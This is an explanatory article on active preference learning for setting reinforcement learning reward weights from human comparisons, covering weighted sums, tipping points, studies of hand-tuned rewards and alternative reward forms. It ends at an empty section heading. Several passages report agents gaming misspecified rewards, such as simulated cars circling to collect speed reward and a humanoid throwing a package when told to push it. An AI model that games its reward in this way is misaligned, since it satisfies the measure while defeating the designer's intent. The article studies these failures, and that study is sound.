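# Active preference learning for reward design in reinforcement learning

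## Reward weights, trajectories and human comparisons

Active preference learning sets a reinforcement learning agent's reward function using human comparisons. A person watches two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm then uses a series of these choices to estimate the numbers in the reward function that would explain them. The method is "active" because an algorithm also picks which two recordings to show, choosing the pair whose comparison should provide the most information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, applied it to simulated driving, household robots and leg exoskeletons.

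Designers usually define a reward function as a weighted sum of several goals. They usually find the weights by trial and error, and a small change in one weight can produce a different policy. The method uses human comparisons to address this problem, though they might only replace it with another. Whether actively selecting the comparisons helps is a separate question. An experiment in which a person's answers lead to a good reward function is not evidence that active selection helps unless the experiment was also run with randomly drawn pairs.

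### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, a program that acts in an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state (for a car, its position and speed and where the other cars are), takes an action such as steering or braking, and receives a reward, which is a single number. In Bıyık's example, a robot reaching for an object on a desk might receive a positive reward for getting closer and a negative one for hitting an obstacle. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

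A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs by chance, so the best policy is the one with the highest average return. Many authors also discount later rewards, shrinking them by a constant factor per step. The arithmetic below omits discounting.

The reward function is the only part of this procedure that represents the behaviour the designer wants. If an unwanted behaviour earns the highest return, a better training algorithm will find that behaviour more reliably.

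### The weighted sum

A designer usually has several measurable quantities rather than one number that captures the whole task. These quantities are called sub-rewards here and features in many papers. In a delivery task, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the robot's path and the types of ground it crossed. For a policy that sets pandemic lockdown rules, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives as examples the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the current restrictions and the hospital capacity. The total reward is the sum of the sub-rewards, each multiplied by its reward weight.

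Write φ(s, a) for the list of sub-rewards at one step and w for the list of weights. The reward at that step is w·φ(s, a), where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up". The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come outside the sum:

R(trajectory) = w·φ(s₀, a₀) + w·φ(s₁, a₁) + … = w·φ(trajectory)

Here φ(trajectory) is the list of totals. It reduces a recording of perhaps thousands of states to a few numbers, and lets a person's judgment of a whole trajectory directly inform the weights that apply at every step. It also discards information. Two trajectories with equal totals have equal returns under every choice of weights, even if a person would see at once that one is worse.

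A car will serve as the running example. Its reward function is

R = ws·speed + wp·progress − wc·collisions

with all three weights positive, so that the minus sign turns collisions into a penalty. Suppose the car has only three possible behaviours:

| Behaviour | Speed | Progress | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Circle at target speed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

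The units are arbitrary. "Speed" is credit for time spent near a target speed, which is easier to earn on empty tarmac than in traffic. The 0.2 is an average, equal to one collision in every five trips, and the example treats these averages as if they were the totals of a single trajectory. The returns are then 2ws + 10wp − 0.2wc for driving, 9ws for circling and zero for staying parked. With all three weights set to 1, the returns are 11.8, 9 and 0, and a competent training algorithm will produce a car that drives to the goal, though fairly similar weights would produce one that circles.

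### Why only relative sizes count

Doubling every weight changes the three returns to 23.6, 18 and 0 but leaves their order, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. The same holds for any positive multiplier, because it scales every return equally. The car's three weights therefore contain only two free numbers, the ratios wp/ws and wc/ws, and raising the collision weight in effect lowers the other two. A progress weight of 10 can be interpreted only alongside the other weights and the units, since progress measured in metres needs a different weight from progress measured in kilometres.

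Learning algorithms have to handle this freedom. Tung and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1, "for uniqueness". Length still carries some meaning under that limit when people make mistakes, because in the usual choice model, which assumes a probability for each answer, a longer vector means that the person chooses more reliably. Scale can also affect training even when it does not change the best policy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread before training on them.

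Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list several changes to a reward function, besides scaling, that leave the best policy unchanged. One is potential shaping, which gives every state a score and adds to each step's reward the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. Some reward functions also produce exactly the same preferences over trajectories, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same policy.

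So the reward function needs to rank behaviour as the designer would, but it doesn't need to recover a "true" set of numbers. Their results, however, describe what remains ambiguous with unlimited data. After twenty answers, the weight vectors that are still plausible may well imply different behaviour for the car.

### From one answer to an inequality

A query is a pair of trajectories shown to a person, who says which is better. Suppose the designer sees the car driving to the goal and the car circling, and prefers the first. Assume for now an error-free chooser, someone who always picks the trajectory with the higher return under the weights they have in mind. Then

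2ws + 10wp − 0.2wc > 9ws

and, after subtracting 2ws and moving the collision term across,

10wp > 7ws + 0.2wc.

The designer's answer rules out some weights, even though the designer never specified any. Setting all three weights to 1 remains possible, since 10 is more than 7.2. Halving the progress weight reduces the left side to 5, which rules out that vector. In general, preferring A to B means w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. Each query defines a hyperplane through the origin in the space of weight vectors, and the answer eliminates everything on one side of it.

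Linear programming is a standard way to search for weights that satisfy many such inequalities at once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it on answers they treat as free of error. They require the preferred trajectory to score higher by a small margin, which rules out the useless solution in which every weight is zero and all trajectories tie.

The car also shows why the choice of query might matter. If the query is "circle" or "stay parked", circling wins under every positive speed weight, so the expected answer would rule out nothing. A sensible designer might well prefer the parked car, but no positive ws can express that preference, and the fault would then lie with the sub-rewards. If the query is "drive" or "stay parked", the answer "drive" gives 2ws + 10wp > 0.2wc, which leaves open whether the trained car will circle. If the query is "drive" or "circle", the answer "drive" alone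 settles the order of all three behaviours, because circling already beats parking.

This small example does little to show the value of active choice. With three behaviours, a random draw finds the useful pair a third of the time, and a person could answer all three queries in a minute. The case for active choice has to come from problems with many sub-rewards and thousands of candidate pairs, where a person would tire long before comparing them all.

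### Why ask for comparisons at all

A designer could instead show the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations and assumes the demonstrations are close to optimal. Bıyık questions this assumption because robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, good demonstrations can take expertise, and people do not always act as they would want a machine to act. He cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

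Asking for a score out of ten avoids the need for demonstrations, but people are poor at keeping to a scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics.

Comparisons are easy to give, but a choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit of information, while a demonstration provides an action for every state it visits. This makes human time the scarce resource, which is the reason to choose the questions carefully.

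### The steps of the method

1. Choose the sub-rewards. The designer decides what to measure. A quantity left out at this point can never receive a weight, whatever people answer later.
2. Collect trajectories. Usually the designer records various policies in a simulator, or has an optimiser generate trajectories to order. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do without the environment and draw imaginary totals from a plausible range for each sub-reward.
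3. Ask. A person sees a pair and says which is better.
4. Update. The algorithm revises its posterior, the probability distribution over weights after the answers so far.
5. Choose the next query. The algorithm scores candidate pairs by how much their answers should narrow the posterior, takes the best one, and returns to step 3.
6. Train. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm produces a policy from the learned reward.
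7. Check. The designer tests whether the reward and the policy match what they wanted.

Steps 3 to 5 form a loop, which Tung and colleagues run for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks only the best single next query. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is because finding the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical for all but small problems. The order of the steps can also vary. Some systems train the agent while they are still asking questions, so that new trajectories come from a partly trained agent.

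Only step 5 uses active learning. The other steps still run if a random draw replaces it, so that version is the natural control experiment.

### Where the method came from

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where an expert could neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the right behaviour but could still say which of two attempts looked better. In each round, the agent showed one new trajectory and the expert ranked it against the best so far. On two small simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rounds. A program stood in for the expert, and neither problem was tested with random queries, so the result supports the use of comparisons more than active choice. A separate artificial test did include random selection, and active selection's advantage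 over it disappeared as the number of dimensions grew. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the algorithm synthesise the trajectories in each query, choosing those that would rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. In simulated driving, this converged faster than approaches without active choice. Christiano and colleagues (2017) scaled up the basic approach of Akrour's group, replacing the hand-picked sub-rewards with a neural network and whole trajectories with clips of one or two seconds. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 queries, in less than an hour. Their rule for selecting queries was crude, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

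The reward models used to train language models are also learned from human comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from early experiments in deep reinforcement learning to summarising text and then to following instructions. The basic recipe trains a language model to respond to requests, fits a reward model to people's preferences between responses, and then optimises the language model against that reward model. It does not include a step for actively choosing the comparisons. People compare written responses instead of trajectories, and the reward model has no named sub-rewards whose weights a designer could read. Lambert now counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

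The weighted sum is still used where the goal is to ask few questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt it because their query-selection procedure depends on it. Other researchers are trying to do without it. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends a query-selection rule developed by Bıyık and colleagues to neural network rewards.

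## How hand-set reward weights go wrong

With all three weights at 1, driving to the goal earns a reward of 11.8, compared with 9 for circling. A designer who tunes by hand sees only how the trained car behaves, and can't tell from one good car how close its weights are to a set that would produce a bad one.

### Tipping points in the car example

Keep ws and wc at 1 and vary the progress weight. Driving then returns 1.8 + 10wp and circling returns 9, so the best behaviour flips from circling to driving as wp passes 0.72. At 0.71, ideal training produces a car that never gets anywhere. At 0.73 it produces one that completes its trips. The same sum for each weight in turn, with the other two held at 1, gives:

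| Weight varied | Driving is best | Circling is best |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (wp) | above 0.72 | below 0.72 |
| Speed (ws) | below 1.4 | above 1.4 |
| Collisions (wc) | below 15 | above 15 |

A designer who worries about crashes might raise wc from 1 to 10 and see no change. Raising it to 20 stops the crashes, but only because the car now circles on empty tarmac. The designer presumably wanted more careful driving, which isn't a possible behaviour in this example. A real simulator may well allow it, and a higher penalty could then produce it.

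All three rows give the same boundary, 10wp = 7ws + 0.2wc, and the query "drive" or "circle" divides the space of weights along it. Starting from equal weights, a 28% cut in wp reaches the boundary, while wc has to rise fifteenfold.

### Why policies change in jumps

A policy's average total for each reward term is fixed, so its return is a linear function of the weights, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) sets out. Each policy's return is therefore a straight line when plotted against one weight. The highest line at each point belongs to the best policy, and the highest stretches join into a convex curve made of straight pieces. The same policy stays best along each piece, which is why raising wc from 1 to 10 doesn't change the best policy. At a corner, two lines cross and another policy becomes best. Because the lines meet there, the best return rises only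 from 9 to 9.1 as wp goes from 0.71 to 0.73, while progress jumps from 0 to 10.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) generalizes this result to explain erratic behaviour in language models. If no single step's reward changes by more than some amount, the best achievable return changes by at most that amount times 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 100. No such limit holds for the policy, because where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the agent from one to the other. Ties are rare in some problems, though. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent moves on a line and its reward is c times its position. It should go right for every positive c and left for every negative one, so only changes in c that cross zero affect the best policy.

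The jumps can also skip behaviour that a designer would have liked. Suppose the car could circle for part of the time and then set off, with totals of 5 for speed, 4 for progress and 0.1 for collisions. Averaging the totals for driving and circling gives 5.5, 5 and 0.1, which is better on speed and progress and equal on collisions. Under any positive weights, the compromise earns less than that average, and so less than the better of the two extremes. Since no positive weights can make the compromise the best policy, a designer who keeps adjusting wp around 0.72 to find it is wasting training runs.

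Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random, a technique called entropy regularisation, can smooth the jumps. Xu proves that this makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it lowers performance. Suppose the car picks each behaviour with probability proportional to e raised to its return. Moving wp from 0.71 to 0.73 then raises the chance of driving from about 47.5% to only 52.5%. Few designers would consider this an improvement, because the car still circles on nearly half its outings.

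### Three meanings of sensitivity

A small change in the weights may produce a visibly different policy. It may also change whether the policy succeeds at the task, which is a narrower matter because two policies can behave differently and both succeed. Which weights work well may also depend on the learning algorithm and its settings, so that weights that work well with one algorithm fail with another. The tipping points above concern ideal training, so they don't show how much the choice of weights depends on the algorithm.

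Changing a weight sometimes barely changes the agent's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained agents to control convection in a fluid by acting on its boundary. Two extra terms in the training loss encouraged smooth control, one across space and one over time. Varying the spatial weight a hundredfold cut the roughness of the control by a factor of three. Varying the temporal weight by the same factor changed the jitter less than retraining with a different random seed did. These weights were meant only to refine the control, so the result is weak evidence about weights that trade one goal against another.

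Changing a reward weight can sharply affect task success in one range and barely affect it in another. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm. Their reward combined a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. In a task of pressing the correct button out of four, agents with a bonus weight of 0.25 mostly approached the buttons without pressing them. At 0.5, success reached 100% under all but one of the effort penalties they tried. Without an effort penalty, success did not suffer even at a weight of 100, although very large bonuses could slow learning. The weight would therefore have seemed unimportant to a designer who started at 8 but critical to one who started at 0.25. One policy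 at 0.5 also touched the buttons from the side before pressing them properly, which the success rate does not measure.

Task success can hide a failure to follow the designer's intent. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) used a weighted sum to steer an already trained robot policy towards a requested route. When the weight was very large, task success recovered to the level of the unsteered policy because the steering no longer followed the request. In the same experiments, the best weight depended on the step size. A weight of 1 worked best at a step size of 8, but its score dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32, where a weight of 0.1 still performed well.

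### Weights that suit only one learning algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of that dependence in reinforcement learning itself. The test uses a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These numbers are weights on four yes-or-no sub-rewards, so the setting fits the weighted sum closely.

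Booth and colleagues allowed each number nine possible values, from −1 to 1, and dropped combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores on the real task. Then they changed one setting and ranked them all again. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

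| What changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means that about 54% of pairs kept their order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In one extreme case, the same four numbers earned an average of about 94,000 over training at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, five of the six algorithm pairings had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth reached 0.25. With so few functions, most of these values are too uncertain to interpret individually.

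These numbers somewhat overstate the problem for a designer who cares about the final policy. The score summed performance over all of training, so a reward function could rank low because the agent learned slowly, even if the agent ended up behaving well. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best for a given reward, regardless of the learning algorithm.

More encouragingly, the weights that transferred best across discount factors rewarded the task itself, without hints about how to do it. The best reward function at a discount factor of 0.99 gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This function is the task score, rescaled and shifted. At a discount factor of 0.5, it did about as well as the best function for that setting, and at 0.8 it beat the best function for that setting by about 107,000 to 88,000.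 At the higher learning rate, however, it fell well behind that setting's best function.

### What experts did with an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Each tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. Nearly all (97%) added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score.

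The study considered 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked at least in the easiest layouts. It found that 15 of them (68%) had overfit their reward functions, meaning that they had tuned them to suit their own choice of algorithm or settings. The test was generous, since it counted a person as overfitting if any reward function they had discarded clearly beat their final choice under any one of three standard algorithms. When the researchers instead compared averages across the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.

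Another failure, besides overfitting, was that 16 of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. Even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly in at least one layout of food and water, so changing the algorithm would not have fixed the problem. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, where 25 of all 30 passed, but failed when they were in opposite corners.

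The weights usually went wrong because people scored each situation by how good it seemed. Most experts (83%) did this at some point, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but together they make drinking forever the best policy. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects about 0.3 a step, or 60 over 200 steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance of getting there before thirst returns, and it then loses reward on every thirsty step back.

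### Driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and wrote to the research teams behind ten of them. Eight teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the sub-rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

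Knox and colleagues tested the reward functions on two trajectories that are easy to rank: a car that stays parked, and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. The researchers also calculated how often a car would have to crash before staying parked earned the higher return. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old driver, though one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

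The running example fails this test badly. With all weights at 1, a trip earns 12 before collisions, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages fewer than 12 collisions a trip. The collision weight wc would have to be 12,000 for parking to score higher once the car crashes more than once in a thousand trips.

Designers have a reason to avoid such numbers. A half-trained car crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay still and never improve. A designer who sees this will lower the penalty until the car moves, which leaves a weight suited to a car that drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Rare crashes are much harder to spot by watching than blatant loopholes, such as cars circling to collect reward. Knox and colleagues found no such loopholes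 in the driving papers, and they suggest that designers may have seen them and removed them through trial and error.

### Evidence that people can set rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise did better than expected. Fifteen participants watched a robot or a self-driving car perform a task, then specified the task both by listing the facts that should hold at the end and by filling in a table of scores. About 47% of the score tables would have reproduced the behaviour, compared with 18% of the goal lists. Many participants had listed facts that were true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. In a later test with only five participants, the videos showed more clearly when facts stopped being true, and the two methods did about equally well, at 67% for score tables and 73% for goal lists.

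This weakens the claim that ordinary people cannot set reward numbers, but it does less to defend hand-set weights in harder problems. The tasks involved no randomness and no way to get stuck in a loop, so the endless drinking seen with the experts' rewards could not arise. Participants also had to match only one behaviour in one setting, whereas the experts' rewards had to work in every layout. Since neither study asked anyone to compare trajectories, neither shows that comparisons would have produced better weights.

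### Searching for weights automatically

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) automated the trial and error in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. Their search program proposed reward weights and algorithm settings, trained a policy with them, and scored it on a separate measure of success, such as the distance a robot walked. They first mapped how weights and settings interact on a simulated lunar landing task. The weight on tilting hardly mattered, but the best weight on distance to the landing pad shifted strongly with the settings, with sharp boundaries between success and failure in places.

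Searching the reward weights and the algorithm's settings together helped most on the harder tasks. With one standard algorithm, a simulated humanoid's median score rose from 3,273 to 5,284 when the search changed only the weights, and to 6,033 when it changed the settings too. On a table-wiping task, changing only the weights raised the score from 101 to 108, while changing only the settings raised it to 132, so the designer's weights were mostly not the problem there. Each search used as much computation as 80 to 133 full training runs.

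The method needs a success measure that the designer trusts. Distance walked is easy to write down, but it doesn't measure whether the robot walks in a way anyone would want. If the designer cares about both speed and comfort, the success measure has to trade one against the other, so the designer still has to choose weights, now for the success measure instead of the reward.

### Rewards written by language models

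Language models can write the whole reward function from a description of the task. In a system called Eureka, a model proposes reward code, trains a policy on each version, and revises the code using numerical results. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Eureka's policies could succeed while ignoring the instruction. In one task, a simulated humanoid was told to push a package to a target while keeping contact with it, but it threw the package there.

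Their own system adds a model that analyzes videos of the trained policy and describes what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, this raised a score for following instructions from 0.47 to 0.70, but task success was lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.52. In a separate test on two tasks, the video analysis accounted for most of the gain in following instructions. Another AI model, not a person, gave those scores, so they are indirect evidence of what a designer would think. Getting this feedback also requires a separate training run for each candidate reward, so five rounds of eight candidates take 40 runs for a single humanoid task.

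## Choosing the sub-rewards and the trajectories to compare

With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to set weights, but still has to decide what to measure and which behaviour to show people. If the designer leaves out a quantity, or shows only pairs that score the same on it, more answers won't show how much weight it should get.

### What to measure

Most designers start with a short list of sub-rewards. For a robot moving among pedestrians, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses five: the smallest gap to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians swerve because of the robot, progress to the goal, smoothness of the path and the number of collisions. Even this list has some overlap. A robot that keeps its distance rarely hits anyone, so many pairs of trajectories will differ on both gap and collisions, and the designer can't tell from one answer which of the two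 the person cared about.

The designer also has to choose a formula for each sub-reward. For simulated driving, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used −(v − 1)² for keeping speed, which is highest when the speed v equals a target of 1. For avoiding the other car, it used −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), where Δx is the gap across the road and Δy is the gap along it. This is −1 when the cars coincide and close to zero when they are far apart. The 7 and the 3, which match the proportions of a car, are also set by hand. The comparisons never adjust them, and a larger weight on the sub-reward increases the penalty without changing its shape.

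Each extra sub-reward adds a weight to learn, so measuring everything is risky. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a simulated robot arm carry coffee past a laptop and a person, and added four irrelevant sub-rewards, such as the distance to an apple. The algorithm began with ten imperfect demonstrations, and chance patterns in them led it to give the irrelevant sub-rewards some weight. Merker and colleagues therefore asked a language model how likely each sub-reward was to be irrelevant, and started the weights of the likely irrelevant ones near zero.

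This alone beat the standard active method. Also discarding what the demonstrations implied about relevant sub-rewards that the demonstrator had neglected improved the results further. With both changes, the learned reward scored 13.0% higher after five simulated answers and 11.3% higher after ten. Both methods picked queries by information gain (the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights), so the improvement came from a better starting point rather than from how the queries were chosen. However, the language model may flag a sub-reward that matters, which then starts out almost as if it were missing until the answers restore its weight.

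### Putting sub-rewards on comparable scales

Katz and colleagues scaled their hand-made sub-rewards so that each one's average over a trajectory lies between -1 and 1. The weights can compensate for any change of units, but scaling changes which reward functions are most probable before the first answer.

If the algorithm for the car starts by treating every mix of positive weights as equally likely, driving to the goal is the best behaviour under about 60% of those mixes in the original units. Dividing each sub-reward by its largest value in the table of behaviours (9 for speed, 10 for progress and 0.2 for collisions) reduces that share to about 25%, because driving is then best only if the progress weight exceeds the collision weight plus 0.78 times the speed weight. The choice of units therefore acts much like hand-set weights, except that answers can overrule it. In either case, a single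 answer preferring "drive" to "circle" corrects the order.

Sub-rewards for rare events need the most careful scaling. For the car, a realistic crash penalty was wc = 12,000, with the other weights at 1. If the algorithm limits the weight vector to length 1, it has to find speed and progress weights of about 0.00008, which it will hardly ever sample. Counting collisions per thousand trips reduces wc to 12.

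### What happens without the collision term

A designer may well think that a car that crashes on every fifth trip should stay parked. If the car's reward includes a collision term, any wc above 60 expresses this preference when the other weights are 1. Without that term, the reward is R = ws·speed + wp·progress. Driving then returns 2ws + 10wp and parking returns zero, so driving scores higher under all positive weights.

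If the reward leaves out collisions, the designer's answers about crashes can distort the other weights. Suppose a query shows two trips to the same goal, both scoring 10 on progress. The first scores 2 on speed and hits nothing, while the second scores 3 and hits a cyclist. The designer picks the first. With collisions in the reward, this gives 2ws + 10wp > 3ws + 10wp − wc, or wc > ws, which is reasonable. Without them, it gives ws < 0, which wrongly implies that the designer dislikes driving near the target speed. A car trained on that reward will drive too slowly and can still hit a cyclist. If the algorithm allows only positive weights, it has to treat the answer as a mistake. If the trips also had the same speed score, the answer would provide no information about the weights.

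Choosing queries well does not protect against misleading correlations in the pool of trajectories. If faster trips tend to crash more, further answers will only increase the algorithm's confidence that speed is bad.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) addresses the same problem for robots that learn from people's corrections instead of from comparisons of trajectories. Its method estimates how well the robot's sub-rewards can explain a correction, and learns less from corrections that fit badly. This significantly reduced unintended learning and kept the benefit of relevant corrections, although it can't supply the missing quantity. The method may be harder to apply to comparisons, because a single answer nearly always fits some set of weights and the misfit shows only when several answers contradict each other.

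*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues for dropping the fixed list of sub-rewards. A newly installed factory robot arm is unlikely to come with sub-rewards for a chair's orientation or the attachment of its legs, and users shouldn't have to program them for each new task.

### Four forms of reward function

A more flexible reward function can sometimes make up for a short list of sub-rewards. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* with a robot playing a kind of mini-golf. The two sub-rewards are the speed and angle of the shot, which are all the robot controls. Eight targets lie within its range. Each user privately gives each target a different score from 2 to 9, and the robot doesn't know where the targets are.

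A weighted sum of speed and angle can reward harder shots or shots further to the left. Because it always increases in one direction, its highest-scoring shot is at the edge of the robot's range, even when the preferred target is in the middle. A designer could fix this by adding the distance to each target as a sub-reward, but that requires knowing the targets in advance.

A Gaussian process avoids this problem while using the same two sub-rewards. It assumes only that similar shots have similar rewards, and it keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every combination of speed and angle. A few answers in favour of shots near one target raise the estimate around that target, so the reward can peak anywhere.

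Ten users answered 15 queries for each of three methods, plus five random ones as a test. They also rated each method's final shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, active queries | 62% | 3.4 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of active choice, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of the reward's form. Both differences were statistically significant, but with ten users and five test queries each, the estimates of their size are rough. Users rated random queries with a suitable reward above active queries with an unsuitable one, so the reward's form mattered more here than active choice.

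Because it is more flexible, a Gaussian process needs more answers than a weighted-sum model when a weighted sum would be enough. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, simulated users whose true reward was a weighted sum. The Gaussian process caught up with a weighted-sum learner when there were two or four sub-rewards, but with ten it was still behind after 200 queries.

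A decision tree sorts states using a series of threshold tests, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives the same reward to every state that reaches the same leaf. A trajectory's return is the sum over leaves of the number of steps it spends at each leaf times that leaf's reward. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum, but the algorithm learns the sub-rewards, which are yes-or-no features. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees using 600 to 620 answers, which they estimated at about an hour of human time.

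In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) then compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 answers from a simulated user. They measured how much performance an agent lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a percentage of the performance gap between an agent trained on the true reward and one acting randomly. Agents trained with the trees lost 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks, while those trained with the networks lost almost nothing. Neither method did much worse with only 250 answers.

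In return, a designer can read the trees. One tree for chasing another aircraft had 17 leaves. It had learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50, but the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, although the ideal distance was 20. A designer could spot that gap before training an agent. With a neural network, they would have to infer it from how the agent flew.

| Form | What it can express | Answers in these studies | Readability |
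|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Steady trade-offs between the listed sub-rewards | 6 to 16, with four or five sub-rewards (Tung and colleagues) | One number per sub-reward |
| Gaussian process | Smooth peaks and dips over a few sub-rewards | 15, with two sub-rewards | A plot, for one or two sub-rewards |
| Decision tree | Thresholds and combinations of them | About 600 from people, 250 to 1,000 simulated | About 20 leaves |
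| Neural network | Almost any function of its inputs | 250 to 1,000 simulated, often far more | Needs separate analysis |

The tasks differ too much for these counts to rank the forms exactly. Estimates for neural networks vary most. Bıyık and colleagues say these networks typically need tens of thousands of answers, but Christiano and colleagues taught their backflip with 900.

### Learned and proposed sub-rewards

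A designer can also keep the weighted sum and let the algorithm add sub-rewards to it. Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 queries each about a simulated car, and fitted weights for four hand-designed sub-rewards: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding the other car. They then trained a small neural network on each driver's answers as a fifth sub-reward.

On 75 further queries, the fifth sub-reward improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The four hand-made sub-rewards already predicted the remaining driver's answers better than anyone else's. With those four alone, nearly every driver's best trajectory looked the same, but adding the fifth made the trajectories differ.

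The designer still has to choose the network's inputs. Katz and colleagues first gave it the distance between the two cars, but not which car was ahead, so one driver's learned sub-reward gave the same value to being in front and being behind. After they added an input for whether the gap was growing, the learned sub-reward showed that this driver preferred to be in front, a preference already present in the driver's answers.

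Another option is to learn the sub-rewards from many people and only the weights from each individual. Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao (2025) did this for language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They learned a general set of sub-rewards from pooled comparisons, then adapted the weights to new users, including those whose preferences were not in the training data.

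Merker and colleagues note that language models can propose sub-rewards from a description of the task. In their experiments, however, the list already existed and the language model only flagged irrelevant entries, which is much easier than noticing that the list lacks a sub-reward for collisions.

### Where the trajectories come from

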